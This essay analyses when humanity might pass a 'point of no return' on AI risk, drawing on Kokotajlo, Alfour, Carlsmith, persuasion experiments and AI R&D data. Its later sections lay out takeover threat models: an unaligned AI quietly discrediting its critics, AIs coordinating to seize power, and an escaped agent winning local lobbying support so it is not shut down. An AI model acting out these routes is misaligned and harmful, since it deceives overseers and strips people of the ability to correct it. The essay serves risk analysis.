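In Yudkowsky's view, there is a datable point of no return, because a misaligned AI able to overpower humanity could end nearly all human influence at once. Davis's objection is therefore much stronger against a slow decline than against a sudden loss, and part of the disagreement is about what AI will do.

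Kokotajlo replied that he agreed with Davis about the ball and had never thought otherwise. His post had defined the point of no return relative to a "we", a group with some influence that might shrink. He also said that he measures the loss from the influence people have now, which answers the objection about Babbage and the Greeks. Even if people had much more influence five years ago, the point of no return comes when "what little influence we have left mostly dries up".

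The reply about "we" is incomplete, since naming a group doesn't settle which actions are open to it. Davis was also unsatisfied that the post mentions gradual loss only briefly, as a possibility to keep in mind. He thinks the loss really is gradual and the single date is at best an approximation. Kokotajlo offered to label the date a "clarifying toy model" if he revised the post.

### A definition with a threshold

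Kokotajlo's idea can be made more exact by writing influence as the difference between two risks. Let N(t) be the risk of catastrophe if a group does nothing from time t onwards, and B(t) the lowest risk it can achieve with the actions still open to it. Its influence is

I(t) = N(t) − B(t).

If a group could cut the risk from 30% to 20%, for example, its influence is ten percentage points. If I(t) is the group's influence at time t, the point of no return is the earliest time after which I(t) always stays below f × I(0), where f is a chosen fraction and I(0) is the group's influence today.

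The choice of f can matter a great deal. The rates in this table are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real rate.

| How influence shrinks | Years until half is left | Years until a tenth is left |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 13.5 | 44.9 |
| 15% a year | 4.3 | 14.2 |
| 30% a year | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| No change for six years, then a sudden loss of 95% | 6 | 6 |

If influence falls by 15% a year, the fraction of today's influence left after t years is 0.85^t. It reaches one half when t = ln 0.5 / ln 0.85, or about 4.3 years. Counting from December 2026, a group that puts the point of no return at half its influence would reach it in 2031, and a group that puts it at a tenth would reach it in 2041. The two groups could agree on every fact and still give dates ten years apart. In the bottom row, they would also agree on the date.

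The table also shows a problem with measuring from the present. Suppose the group loses 15% of its influence a year and sets its threshold at one half. In 2026 it expects to reach the point of no return in 2031. If it measures again in 2031 from the influence it has then, the point moves to 2035. If it kept remeasuring, the point of no return would always be 4.3 years away, even when the group had almost no influence left. To avoid this, it has to keep 2026 as the baseline or set the threshold as an amount of risk, such as one percentage point.

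The definition needs another change, because a group's influence over a risk also falls if somebody else removes the danger. Similarly, when the Webb telescope ruled out a collision between 2024 YR4 and the Moon, nobody could reduce the risk any further because none was left. A moment should therefore count as a point of no return only if B(t), the lowest risk the group can still achieve, remains high.

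### Whose influence counts

According to Rosenbacke's *Who Can Say No?* (2026), the leaders of the largest AI laboratories called for slower development in September 2026 but said that none of them could slow down alone. If they are right, each company has little influence by itself, but together they may have a lot.

Suppose there are three leading companies and a 30% risk of catastrophe. If only one slows down, the risk falls to 29%. If all three slow down, it falls to 10%. Each company acting alone has one percentage point of influence, and the three together have 20. Humanity's influence therefore isn't the sum of what its members could do separately, and humanity may keep most of its influence long after no member acting alone has any. But those 20 points are only useful if the companies can reach an agreement or a government can impose one.

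A single company may also have more influence than this calculation allows, because others might copy it. Rosenbacke looked at fifty older accountability mechanisms and found that almost all began as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. A company that slowed down alone might be worth more than one percentage point if its example made a law easier to pass.

Governments can gain influence as well as lose it. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* points out that the leading AI projects are in the West and that the United States currently controls the supply of advanced chips. If powerful AI takes longer to arrive, China is more likely to make its own advanced chips and its companies are more likely to take the lead. The American government could then pass its point of no return, at least for plans that rely on withholding chips, while China's influence was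 still growing. The United States would also find it harder to get an agreement with China by threatening its chip supply, though it might still get one by offering something in return.

Safety researchers may run out of influence earlier than either government. But one reader of Kokotajlo's post described today's researchers as blind to the outcomes they are trying to shape, and said they will know more and be able to do more over time. If so, their influence might rise for several years before it fell, and a steady 15% decline would be the wrong model.

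Whether people have control depends on who they are and what they want to control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. It argues that control comes in degrees, that one group can have it when another has lost it, and that losing it at a lower level doesn't always mean losing it at a higher one. For example, a hospital's managers might lose control of the operating schedule because they don't understand how an AI sets it, but still control the hospital because they can replace the AI. Similarly, people might lose their influence over what AI does to culture years before they lose the ability to prevent extinction, so each outcome needs its own date.

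### Which actions count as possible

In June 2025 Sam Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes this remark and asks whether AI has crossed such a threshold. An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole, and nothing that crosses it can get out. Altman didn't say whose options had run out or which ones. His own company still had options, since it was able to pause its frontier training more than a year later.

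At the other extreme, one reader of Kokotajlo's post noted that somebody could always, in principle, type in the code for a safe superintelligence. If that counts as a possible action, there is hardly any point of no return. Nobody knows what to type, though, so planners should count only actions that a group could find out about and carry out.

Politics makes a point of no return harder to date. Gabriel Alfour's *AI Timelines and Points of No Return* (2025) distinguishes a "hard" point of no return, when AI systems can prevent people from turning them off, from a "soft" one, when people could turn them off but no longer have enough political will to do it. If a shutdown counts as possible whenever somebody can physically carry it out, only the hard point matters, but the soft point matters too if governments must also be willing to order it.

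The same issue arose in the climate study. Its most extreme case was an instant end to greenhouse gas emissions, which no government was going to attempt. Even its slower programme was ambitious, because renewables had taken about two decades to reach 3.6% of the world's energy. Aengenheyster and colleagues gave a separate deadline for each programme without trying to decide which was politically realistic, and people who worry about AI could do the same.

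Different lists of actions can also produce different dates for the same story. One of Alfour's readers placed the point of no return in *AI 2027* at the decision to declare Agent-4 innocent. But if researchers had never caught Agent-4, the reader would put it earlier, when the company made choices such as using too little computing power for alignment checks. Tracing the outcome to earlier choices is a reasonable way to assign blame, but it pushes the date back towards Davis's ancient Greeks, because some still earlier choice would also have made a difference. For planning, it's enough to ask what people can still do.

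### Whether people could win influence back

Another of Alfour's readers asked how a lack of political will could be a point of no return if the will might come back later. Alfour conceded that he had written this badly. He meant a state in which "everything is so captive" that governments no longer have any independent will to govern, rather than a period when nobody happens to want regulation.

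Alfour thinks the world has already passed some lesser points of no return. He says a single G20 country could once conceivably have made banning superintelligence a priority, or a Western country could have led a fight against the big technology companies. The reader thought both were still conceivable. Xi Jinping might decide that superintelligence had to be stopped and use a nuclear threat to demand negotiations. Voters who had lost their jobs might elect a party that opposed AI, although the reader worried that four years between elections could be too long. The reader admitted that these scenarios were unpleasant and might not work, but because they are conceivable, Alfour would need to explain what prevents such a reversal. It isn't enough that nobody is attempting one now.

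The date can change by years depending on whether the definition allows for recovery. Suppose a group's influence falls to 8% of its present level in 2032, climbs to 40% after an accident in 2034, and drops below 10% for good in 2040. If the threshold is 10%, the group first crosses it in 2032 but doesn't reach the point of no return until 2040. In 2033 its members couldn't tell from their influence alone whether the loss was permanent, so they would need an argument about what could still happen.

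### Scoring human agency

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate how much influence people have from whether they could recover it. They score effective human agency from 0 to 1. A score of 0 means people have no meaningful agency, and a score of 1 means they can effectively shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the rules that govern AI. A second quantity, Q, is the probability that people avoid a permanent loss of agency once a dangerous process has begun.

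People can have little agency now but a good chance of avoiding its permanent loss, or the reverse, so a planner who looks only at current agency can misjudge which society is in more danger. In an emergency, people might score only 0.2 for agency but have a 90% chance of avoiding permanent loss, because their institutions are intact and the emergency will pass. In a comfortable, automated society, they might score 0.8 but have only a 30% chance, because each year they hand over more of the means of changing course.

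Sienicki and Sienicki require more than a low value of either quantity to prove that the loss is permanent. Realistic ways of restoring people's influence must also be gone for good, and somebody has to show why they won't return. This test is stricter than Kokotajlo's phrase about influence "mostly" drying up, and it deals directly with the problem of political will. It also makes the point of no return very hard to recognise when it comes, because the evidence concerns things that haven't happened yet.

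Sienicki and Sienicki describe the agency scale as an orientation, not a measurement in the ordinary sense, and leave open how influence is distributed. Two people who score 0.5 each have an average of 0.5, and so do two people who score 1 and 0, although one of them is powerless. The square root of the product is 0.5 for the first pair and 0 for the second. Choosing between these formulas requires a judgement about how much inequality matters, and the choice could move the point of no return by decades if power became concentrated in a few hands.

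Researchers who want to build AIs that protect human power have had to make such choices explicitly. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) bases its measure on people's ability to attain a wide range of goals, and combines the results across people and over time. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops the same approach and includes settings for how much weight to give goals that people can reach soon or reliably. Changing these settings changes the result even if people's circumstances stay the same.

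Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking several indicators rather than a single score. Besides economic indicators, these include how much popular content AI creates, how complex legislation has become, and how well democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. Researchers could start collecting most of this data now. But the indicators may conflict. For example, laws might become more complex in a decade when voters were unusually successful at changing them, and there is no agreed way to turn the two trends into a date.

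### Planning by remaining influence

Much of Kokotajlo's career advice still works without a date. Someone choosing between a quick plan and a slow one needs to know how much influence will be left when each produces results, but doesn't have to decide how much loss counts as a point of no return. Suppose the quick plan takes one year and the slow plan ten, and the slow plan would do three times as much good if influence never changed. If influence shrinks by 15% a year, the quick plan is worth 0.85 and the slow one 3 × 0.85^10, or about 0.59, so the quick plan is better. At 5% a year the values are 0.95 and 1.80, so the slow one is better. The two are equal at about 11.5% a year.

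The same calculation covers a sudden loss. If there is a 15% chance each year that all remaining influence disappears, a planner's expected influence after ten years is again 0.85^10 of today's, about 20%. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that the loss will be abrupt can use the same method as someone who expects a slow decline, though they may well disagree about the rate.

The rate needn't be constant either. *What's going on with 'crunch time'?* (2023), whose author thanks both Kokotajlo and Kulveit for their help, recommends thinking about all the decisions that will affect how transformative AI turns out. Some matter more or are easier to influence than others, and both the decisions and the chances to influence them are spread unevenly over time. Many of the important ones might fall within a short period, which people call "crunch time". They might also come in several bursts, or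 at different times for people in government and people in AI laboratories. Being ready before each burst would then be more useful to a planner than knowing when the last one ends.

A shared date does help people coordinate. Henk Dijkstra, who co-wrote the climate study, hoped a deadline would make politicians act more urgently. The start of crunch time could similarly be a signal for many people at once to stop preparing and start using whatever influence they have, but only if they can recognise it. The 2023 post contrasts a world in which someone's confidence that crunch time has begun jumps from 5% to 65% with one in which it stays at 48% indefinitely. In the second world, people might never agree to act, and the laboratories could make this more likely by keeping key information private.

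Whether the loss is gradual or sudden also affects what people can learn by checking how much time they have. If influence shrinks by 15% a year, a group that checks again after five years will find that it has about 44% left and can adjust its plans. If the group instead faces a 15% chance each year of losing everything, after five years it will have either all of its influence or none. Still having all of it would be no reason to think the next year was any safer.

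## Whether influence could be lost before growth or capability jumps

A group that can't measure its own influence might watch for a more visible sign that time is running out, such as a jump in economic growth. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that this sign could come years too late. He was answering people who found ordinary growth reassuring. They reasoned that if AI were going to transform the economy within five years, it would already be adding at least a little to growth.

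### Two capabilities and two delays

Organisations take time to adopt AI, so it speeds up growth only after a delay. A loss of influence would also result from AI capabilities, but perhaps from different ones and after a different delay. Kokotajlo compares forecasting AI from growth to predicting future fossil fuel use from the world's temperature.

Suppose AI that could speed up the economy arrives in year 3 and takes six years to spread widely enough to do so. AI that could end people's influence arrives in year 5 and takes one year to act. People then lose their influence in year 6, but growth doesn't jump until year 9. If the first kind of AI spreads in two years instead of six, growth jumps in year 5, and people have a year's notice.

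More generally, let growth-causing AI arrive in year g and take s years to spread, and let influence-ending AI arrive in year p and take r years to act. People lose their influence before growth jumps if p + r < g + s, which is the same as

s − r > p − g.

Influence is lost before growth jumps only if the useful AI's extra delay is longer than its head start. In the example, the head start is two years. The extra delay is five years if the useful AI spreads slowly, so influence is lost first, but only one year if it spreads fast, so growth jumps first. The order changes when spreading takes three years.

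Kokotajlo thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who expects the two events to happen at about the same time, since they would have to show that the capabilities are closely related and that the delays are similar. This is a good argument against relying on growth as a signal. But with four uncertain dates, growth could just as easily come first. Kokotajlo accepts that it might do so by years, and claims only that influence being lost first is "reasonably likely".

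To say more, he needs a reason to expect the political delay to be shorter. One reason is that speeding up the world economy means designing new products, building factories and competing with established firms, whereas a war or a political struggle can be over within a couple of years. Another is that AI has to be cheaper than human workers before it can replace millions of them, but a political faction might pay a million dollars a day for one brilliant AI adviser.

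### Routes to an early loss of influence

Kokotajlo lists nine ways people could pass a point of no return before growth speeds up. One is "unknown unknowns", which covers anything he has missed. The other eight fall into six groups.

| What the route requires | How it might happen | Does it need a sudden jump in capability? |
|---|---|---|
| A capability jump | AI soon does everything well, or research tools improve so fast that a dangerous system exists before earlier ones have spread | Yes |
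| Political or military takeover | An AI gains control of the important parts of the world before it transforms the economy | No, if skill at politics or war comes early |
| Neutralised opposition | An unaligned AI helps to persuade the authorities to ignore people who warn about it | No |
| People using AI as a tool | A project that dismisses the risk uses AI to win the argument, or somebody uses new tools to cause a catastrophe | No |
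| Hoarded technology | Rival powers keep their best AI off the market | No |
| Damaged public reasoning | Persuasion tools make it much harder for people to solve the problem together | No |

Neutralising the opposition probably requires the least of the AI. Suppose a company's AI is unaligned because its safety method is faulty. Many respected people will already be saying that the method worked and that the critics are paranoid, so the AI only has to support them. It can then wait, because nobody with any power is trying to correct it.

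Hoarding explains why growth might stay normal while AI became very powerful, but not why people would lose their influence, so it has to combine with one of the other routes. For the catastrophe route, Kokotajlo says that dozens of actors can already cause an existential catastrophe while none can speed up world growth. If so, causing a catastrophe is easier than speeding up growth, but it doesn't follow that AI will make a catastrophe likely before it makes people richer.

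Kokotajlo also argues that growth is a poor guide whether the strategically important AI skills arrive together or separately. If they arrive together, he thinks a fast takeoff is more likely, and growth will jump only after it is too late. If they arrive separately, the skills that end people's influence could come before or after the ones that speed up the economy. However, the skills could arrive together slowly. If AI improved at everything over ten years and spread through the economy as it did so, growth would rise along with the danger and be quite a useful signal.

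### Useful tasks and dangerous tasks

Kokotajlo argues that AI could bring about a point of no return before it speeds up economic growth, even though there are many more ways for AI to be useful than to be dangerous. Economies are always automating something, he says, so a few useful applications aren't enough to speed up growth. That happens only when machines take over an unusually large share of tasks. He supposes that the share is 30%, and says it "doesn't seem crazy" that those tasks would include enough to open at least one route to a point of no return.

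How convincing this is depends on how many abilities a route requires. Suppose AI masters tasks in random order and has mastered 30% of them. If a route requires two particular tasks, the chance that AI can do both is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. With nine independent routes like this, the chance that at least one is open is

1 − (1 − 0.3²)⁹ ≈ 57%.

If each route requires three particular tasks, the chance falls to about 22%, and if each requires five, it is only about 2%.

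AI doesn't master tasks in random order. Chatbots could hold a persuasive conversation well before robots could do most physical work. This order supports Kokotajlo's reply, because persuasion may be enough to neutralise opponents or damage public debate. A military takeover would require many more abilities, including some physical ones, so his reply is much stronger for routes that depend on persuasion than for those that depend on force. The objection also requires less growth than he allows. Automating 10% of tasks might not transform the economy, but economists might still notice it, which would give some warning.

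### European conquest

Kokotajlo's historical precedent is the European conquest of much of the world. Hernán Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. Historians usually date the start of the industrial revolution to about 1760, and Kokotajlo thinks world growth picked up around 1850. So on his account, people elsewhere had lost most of their chance to change which cultures would dominate before output began to grow unusually fast. The European empires fought each other throughout, which is why he doesn't expect rivalry between AIs to protect people.

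One of Kokotajlo's readers objected that growth was already unusual by 1700, especially in the countries that mattered. Population is a rough guide to output in this period. In what is now the United Kingdom, it grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, and by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. World population growth also rose, from 0.09% to 0.18%. Kokotajlo agreed that it is better to look at the most advanced countries than at the whole world, and said the exchange had made him think the precedent gave less support to a long gap between the loss of influence and faster growth.

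Spain fits his argument better than Britain does. The Spanish conquered Mexico and Peru in the sixteenth century, but nobody would have guessed this from Spain's population growth, which was only 0.13% a year between 1500 and 1700, compared with 0.11% over the previous five centuries.

The comparison has other limits. European diseases killed a large part of the population of the Americas, and AI may have no such advantage. Conquest and industrial growth also had partly separate causes, since ships and guns were not early versions of the steam engine. With AI, the same systems might cause both the loss of influence and fast growth, which would tend to bring their dates closer together. And the Philippines and Indonesia regained their independence in the 1940s, so some of the influence that people had lost by 1700 eventually returned. Kokotajlo himself warns against relying heavily on historical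 analogies. This one shows that conquest can come before fast growth, but it gives little basis for estimating how likely that is with AI.

### Capability and growth in 2025–26

When Kokotajlo wrote his post, AI contributed very little to the economy, and few people used it at work. The years since are a better test of whether growth lags behind capability.

AI capability has risen steeply. In March 2024, Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks that take a person about four minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a finding by METR that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, could work for at least 16 hours. That is 240 times as long, or nearly eight doublings. The doubling time has shortened from about seven months to about four. AI systems also scored about 20% in 2024 on a benchmark for reproducing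 the results of published research, and saturated it fifteen months later.

The American economy has changed much less. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year before, at the low end of its range over the past two years. Axios reported that the economy grew at an annualized rate of 4.3% in the third quarter. This is strong for a rich country, but it covers only one quarter and is far below the 19% that marks the middle of Christiano's slow takeoff.

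Even the 4.3% is only partly a sign that AI is making people more productive. The government had revised the figure upwards, partly because of business investment in the AI build-out. Building a data centre adds to output even if the AI it later runs does nothing useful, so some of the growth comes from what investors expect AI to do.

Revenue gives an earlier signal and is closely related to the market value of AI projects, which Kokotajlo prefers to world output as a proxy. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. According to You and Bye, these companies are growing about as fast as any company of their size ever has, or faster.

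These sums are still tiny beside a world economy of more than $100 trillion. OpenAI's $40 billion is about 0.04% of that. But if its revenue kept tripling every year, it would reach about $3.2 trillion in four years, or roughly 3% of today's world output. Companies rarely sustain such growth for long, and revenue isn't the same as extra output, since customers may be spending less on something else. Still, the calculation shows how growth statistics could look normal for years and then change quickly.

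Slow growth may also reflect the gap that Narayanan sees between test results and useful products. If so, the economy is further behind AI's test scores than behind its real abilities. Both explanations are probably partly right, and productivity figures alone can't show how much each contributes.

### How long AI might take to spread

In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives numbers for both of Kokotajlo's delays. He defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and the "diffusion gap" as the time from AGI's arrival until AI actually does half of those jobs. He sees a 25% chance that the gap will be under three years and a 50% chance that it will be under ten.

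Alexander starts with the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. AI has spread faster so far, and it might also aid its own adoption by doing work that companies would otherwise hire computer specialists and trainers to do. He thinks the gap for AI could exceed three years mainly because of regulation, though he notes that regulation has delayed even Waymo's self-driving cars by only about five years.

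The post also gives a 50% chance that AI will take less than four years to go from AGI to being obviously smarter than the greatest human geniuses in 90% of fields. So in most of the futures Alexander imagines, superhuman AI exists before human-level AI has finished spreading. This supports Kokotajlo's claim that AI's capabilities will be slow to show up in the economy.

In Alexander's most likely scenario, however, the point of no return comes at about the same time as output soars, not before. AGI arrives in 2031, and AI does more than half of jobs by the late 2030s. He gives a 50% chance that the point of no return will come within ten years of AGI, the same as his estimate for the diffusion gap. He thinks an AI would probably have to be superhuman and widely deployed, or else far beyond human intelligence, before people lost any plausible chance of stopping it. He allows one exception,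 that AI might become superhuman at persuasion first and then convince people not to stop it, even though it hadn't yet spread widely or overtaken them at everything else.

Alexander and Kokotajlo differ partly because they define the point of no return differently. Alexander's definition requires that people can no longer stop an AI that wants to eliminate humanity, while Kokotajlo's requires only that they have lost most of their influence over the risk, which could happen earlier. They also disagree about facts, since Kokotajlo thinks it may take very little AI to neutralise the people who would object.

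A long delay before growth speeds up could even be useful. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* points out that governments might keep AI from transforming housing or medicine, so very strong AI tools could exist without making everybody rich. It argues that the same restrictions probably wouldn't stop people from using these tools for AI safety. In the worked example, researchers would have capable AI from year 3 and could use it to work on alignment until they lost their influence in year 6. Whether this helped would depend on how companies divided the AI's time between safety and building the next model.

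### AI that does AI research

AI research is one kind of work that AI could greatly affect without visibly changing the economy, because only a few thousand people do it at the leading companies. If AI speeds up research but not the rest of the economy, dangerous capabilities arrive sooner but growth does not.

Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing reported by Infobae. Daily code output per engineer was more than 45 times its 2024 level. Anthropic also estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people were still supervising the work.

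None of these figures measures how much faster Anthropic is making progress. METR investigated this in an 11-week study, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. By METR's estimate, progress has only about doubled, even though each engineer contributes dozens of times as much code.

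The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

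If the pace of research doubled in year 3 of the worked example, the two years of progress needed for influence-ending AI would take only one. That AI would arrive in year 4, and people would lose their influence in year 5. If useful AI took six years to spread, this would still be four years before growth jumped. If it took two years, growth would also jump in year 5, so the jump would no longer give people a year's notice.

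METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI in a continuing loop, less than a year away. He adds that the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could appear. The doubling has too wide a range to extrapolate from safely, but Kokotajlo's scenario about fast-improving research tools requires this sort of progress.

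Research can speed up without Anthropic's staff losing control of it. METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of July 2026 were low, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is supposed to come well before the danger, so the finding suggests that less time may remain than Anthropic thought.

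### What chatbots can persuade people to do

Persuasion matters for two of the routes that need no jump in capability, because AI could use it to neutralise opponents and to damage public reasoning. Researchers can also study persuasion long before AI is able to take over.

Chatbots have been very persuasive in experiments. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes three experiments in which 76,977 people talked with one of 19 models that tried to persuade them on one of 707 issues. Kobi Hackenburg, one of the researchers, says in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) that very small, widely available models can be trained to be as persuasive as massive ones. That supports Kokotajlo's view that persuasion tools might do damage without any leap in general intelligence. It also means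 that many groups could have these tools, including groups that disagree with each other.

Other experiments tested whether chatbots could sway voters towards a candidate. A chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). Similar chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 percentage points in experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles.

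Chatbots can also be more persuasive than skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. AI's advantage seems to come from writing longer replies faster. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

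Changing people's opinions doesn't always change what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 14,779 people. In the later one, a conversation with AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on behaviour was concentrated among people who already agreed with the cause. AI might therefore be especially useful for mobilising supporters of a cause, including the cause of slowing AI down.

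In nearly all of this research, people agreed to talk to a chatbot that openly argued for something. The newest experiment tested covert persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot to use for everyday tasks. For some of them, it quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. After eight weeks, it had shifted their views by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views normally vary). A single openly persuasive conversation shifted views by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote, the covert persuasion would be worth about 1 percentage point and the open conversation about 21.

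Two things weakened the secret campaign. The chatbot found few chances to raise the subject, so being assigned to it increased the share of people who heard its side by only 51 percentage points. Those who heard it changed their views by only about 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Multiplying 0.068 by 0.51 gives roughly the overall effect of 0.034. A passing mention in a conversation about something else is much less persuasive than a long argument. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, which would be a problem for a company that tried this on its customers.

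A short warning can also make people more resistant to AI persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies, with final samples of 1,992 and 1,216 people, in which such a warning cut the effect of AI persuasion by about 46%. Cost is less of an obstacle to AI persuasion. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, describes estimates that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 by traditional methods, though traditional campaigns currently find it easier to reach many people.

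These results make it less likely that chatbots are already changing most people's politics without their knowledge. They are less reassuring about the route in which AI neutralises its opponents, because that might require persuading only a few officials. An official who asks an AI adviser whether a safety method works has raised the subject herself and may spend hours discussing it, so the shortage of openings that limited Velez and colleagues' chatbot would not protect her. No experiment has tested this kind of persuasion over months on someone who relies on the AI for her job.

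The experiments also don't measure public reasoning as a whole, since moving someone's view of basic income by a few points is different from leaving a society unable to agree on what is true. If rival factions all use AI to persuade, their efforts might partly cancel out, or people might stop trusting anything they read. Telling which is happening would take years of data on how well societies settle disagreements, and the effects of chatbots would be hard to separate from those of television, social media and ordinary politics.

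### Late growth and lost influence

The record up to late 2026 supports Kokotajlo's claim that growth lags behind capability. AI's abilities have risen much faster than American productivity, AI companies' revenue has moved well before national output, and AI has visibly affected AI research while the wider economy still looks fairly normal. A four-year doubling of world output is therefore a late signal for when to start worrying about AI.

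The claim that people are already losing their influence is separate, and slow growth is not evidence for it. Slow growth means only that such a loss might not show up in economic figures. The evidence for an actual loss is much weaker. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research, but people supervised it. Chatbots can win arguments, but usually only with people who agree to have them. Workers' share of income has fallen to a record low, but most of the decline came before recent AI. OpenAI was also still able to shelve a model that had failed its tests.

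The worked example also shows why normal growth should offer little reassurance. In year 4, useful AI exists but hasn't yet spread. Growth is still normal whether it will jump next year or in five years, so people can't tell from the growth figures whether they will get a warning. They would learn more by watching how quickly businesses adopt AI and how often officials and company directors act on its advice without being able to check it.

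## What an early point of no return does to the no-retries premise

If people can lose their influence while growth still looks normal, they can also lose the chance to fix alignment failures, even while no AI can yet overpower them. The no-retries premise leaves out this possibility. Both sides of the debate over the premise ask how much developers can learn before the first fatal failure, and they mostly assume that someone will be able to act on the lessons. Whether that assumption is safe depends partly on how a fatal failure would happen.

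Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, points out that a critical try needn't be frightening. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water is betting their life that it isn't poisoned and couldn't learn from being wrong, but it is a very good bet. People also got the Moon landing right on the first try, because they had practised enough in less dangerous conditions. So the worry about AI also depends on the claim that developers can't learn enough from safer systems to be confident about the dangerous one.

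### Four ways AIs could be able to take over

Carlsmith distinguishes four situations in which AIs could hold a decisive strategic advantage over humanity, each with its own first critical try.

| What AIs could do | What disaster requires | Whether people could avoid the situation, in Carlsmith's view |
|---|---|---|
| One AI agent could take over alone | That agent tries | Yes, if the rest of the world stays strong enough to resist any single agent |
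| Several could take over by coordinating, and are able to coordinate | All of them try, and work together | Harder, but people could rely less on AI agents as guards and stop them from coordinating |
| Several could take over without coordinating, if all sought power within a short time | All of them seek power at about the same time | Harder still, because cutting off communication isn't enough |
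| Several could take over without coordinating, even if their attempts came over a long time | All of them seek power at some point in that time | Easier than the short case, because people have time to correct each attempt |

Carlsmith counts copies of a model as a single agent if they are working towards the same goals for the world, and he includes any successors they train to share those goals. A single agent could therefore be a million copies running in many data centres.

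He thinks people should try to ensure that no single agent can ever take over, by keeping power widely distributed and improving their defences as AI improves. But this could lead to the situation in the second row. To stop a superhuman hacker, people may need a superhuman AI in charge of computer security, and to check the work of an AI they can't understand, they may need another AI. The guards and the AIs they watch might then be able to take over if they acted together, although none of them could do it alone. They might be unable to organise this, since they might have no private way to communicate. People could also rely partly on tools that aren't agents and whose behaviour they can verify. Even so, Carlsmith thinks some set of AIs will probably become able to take over by coordinating if development continues unabated.

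AIs that can't communicate might still act at about the same time. A war or a natural disaster could give many of them a good opportunity to seize power, or one AI's attempt could prompt others to join in. Carlsmith thinks it highly unlikely that uncoordinated AIs would all act at exactly the same moment. One of his readers was less sure, because the AIs might all notice the same event and treat it as a signal.

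A longer period gives people more chances to respond. In Carlsmith's example, Agent A escapes from a laboratory and copies itself onto servers in one country. Agent B later does the same in another country, perhaps without knowing about Agent A. People have to deal with both escapes at once if they are a few days apart, but may have fully recovered from the first if the second begins six months later.

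But the six months between the escapes help only if people use them to shut Agent A down. Suppose Agent A's copies spend that time doing cheap, reliable work for local businesses, which then lobby against shutting down the servers. When Agent B escapes, Agent A is still running, and the government is no better off than if both had escaped in the same week. Carlsmith's reason for optimism about the long case, that people can notice and correct each attempt, holds only while they keep the power to do so.

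Another of Carlsmith's readers thought that people would probably lose meaningful control before any AI, or any set of AIs, could take over. The reader proposed defining a critical try more broadly, as starting a new process that people are unlikely to stop even if it goes badly, whether because they can't or because they won't. By this definition, a country that comes to depend on AI for most of its tax revenue might have made a critical try without building anything dangerous.

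### Counting usable retries

On the usual reading of the no-retries premise, developers can keep trying until the first fatal failure. But a retry is usable only if people still have the power and time to correct the mistake. If the point of no return comes before that failure, any attempts made after it are of very little use, because nobody can put the results into practice.

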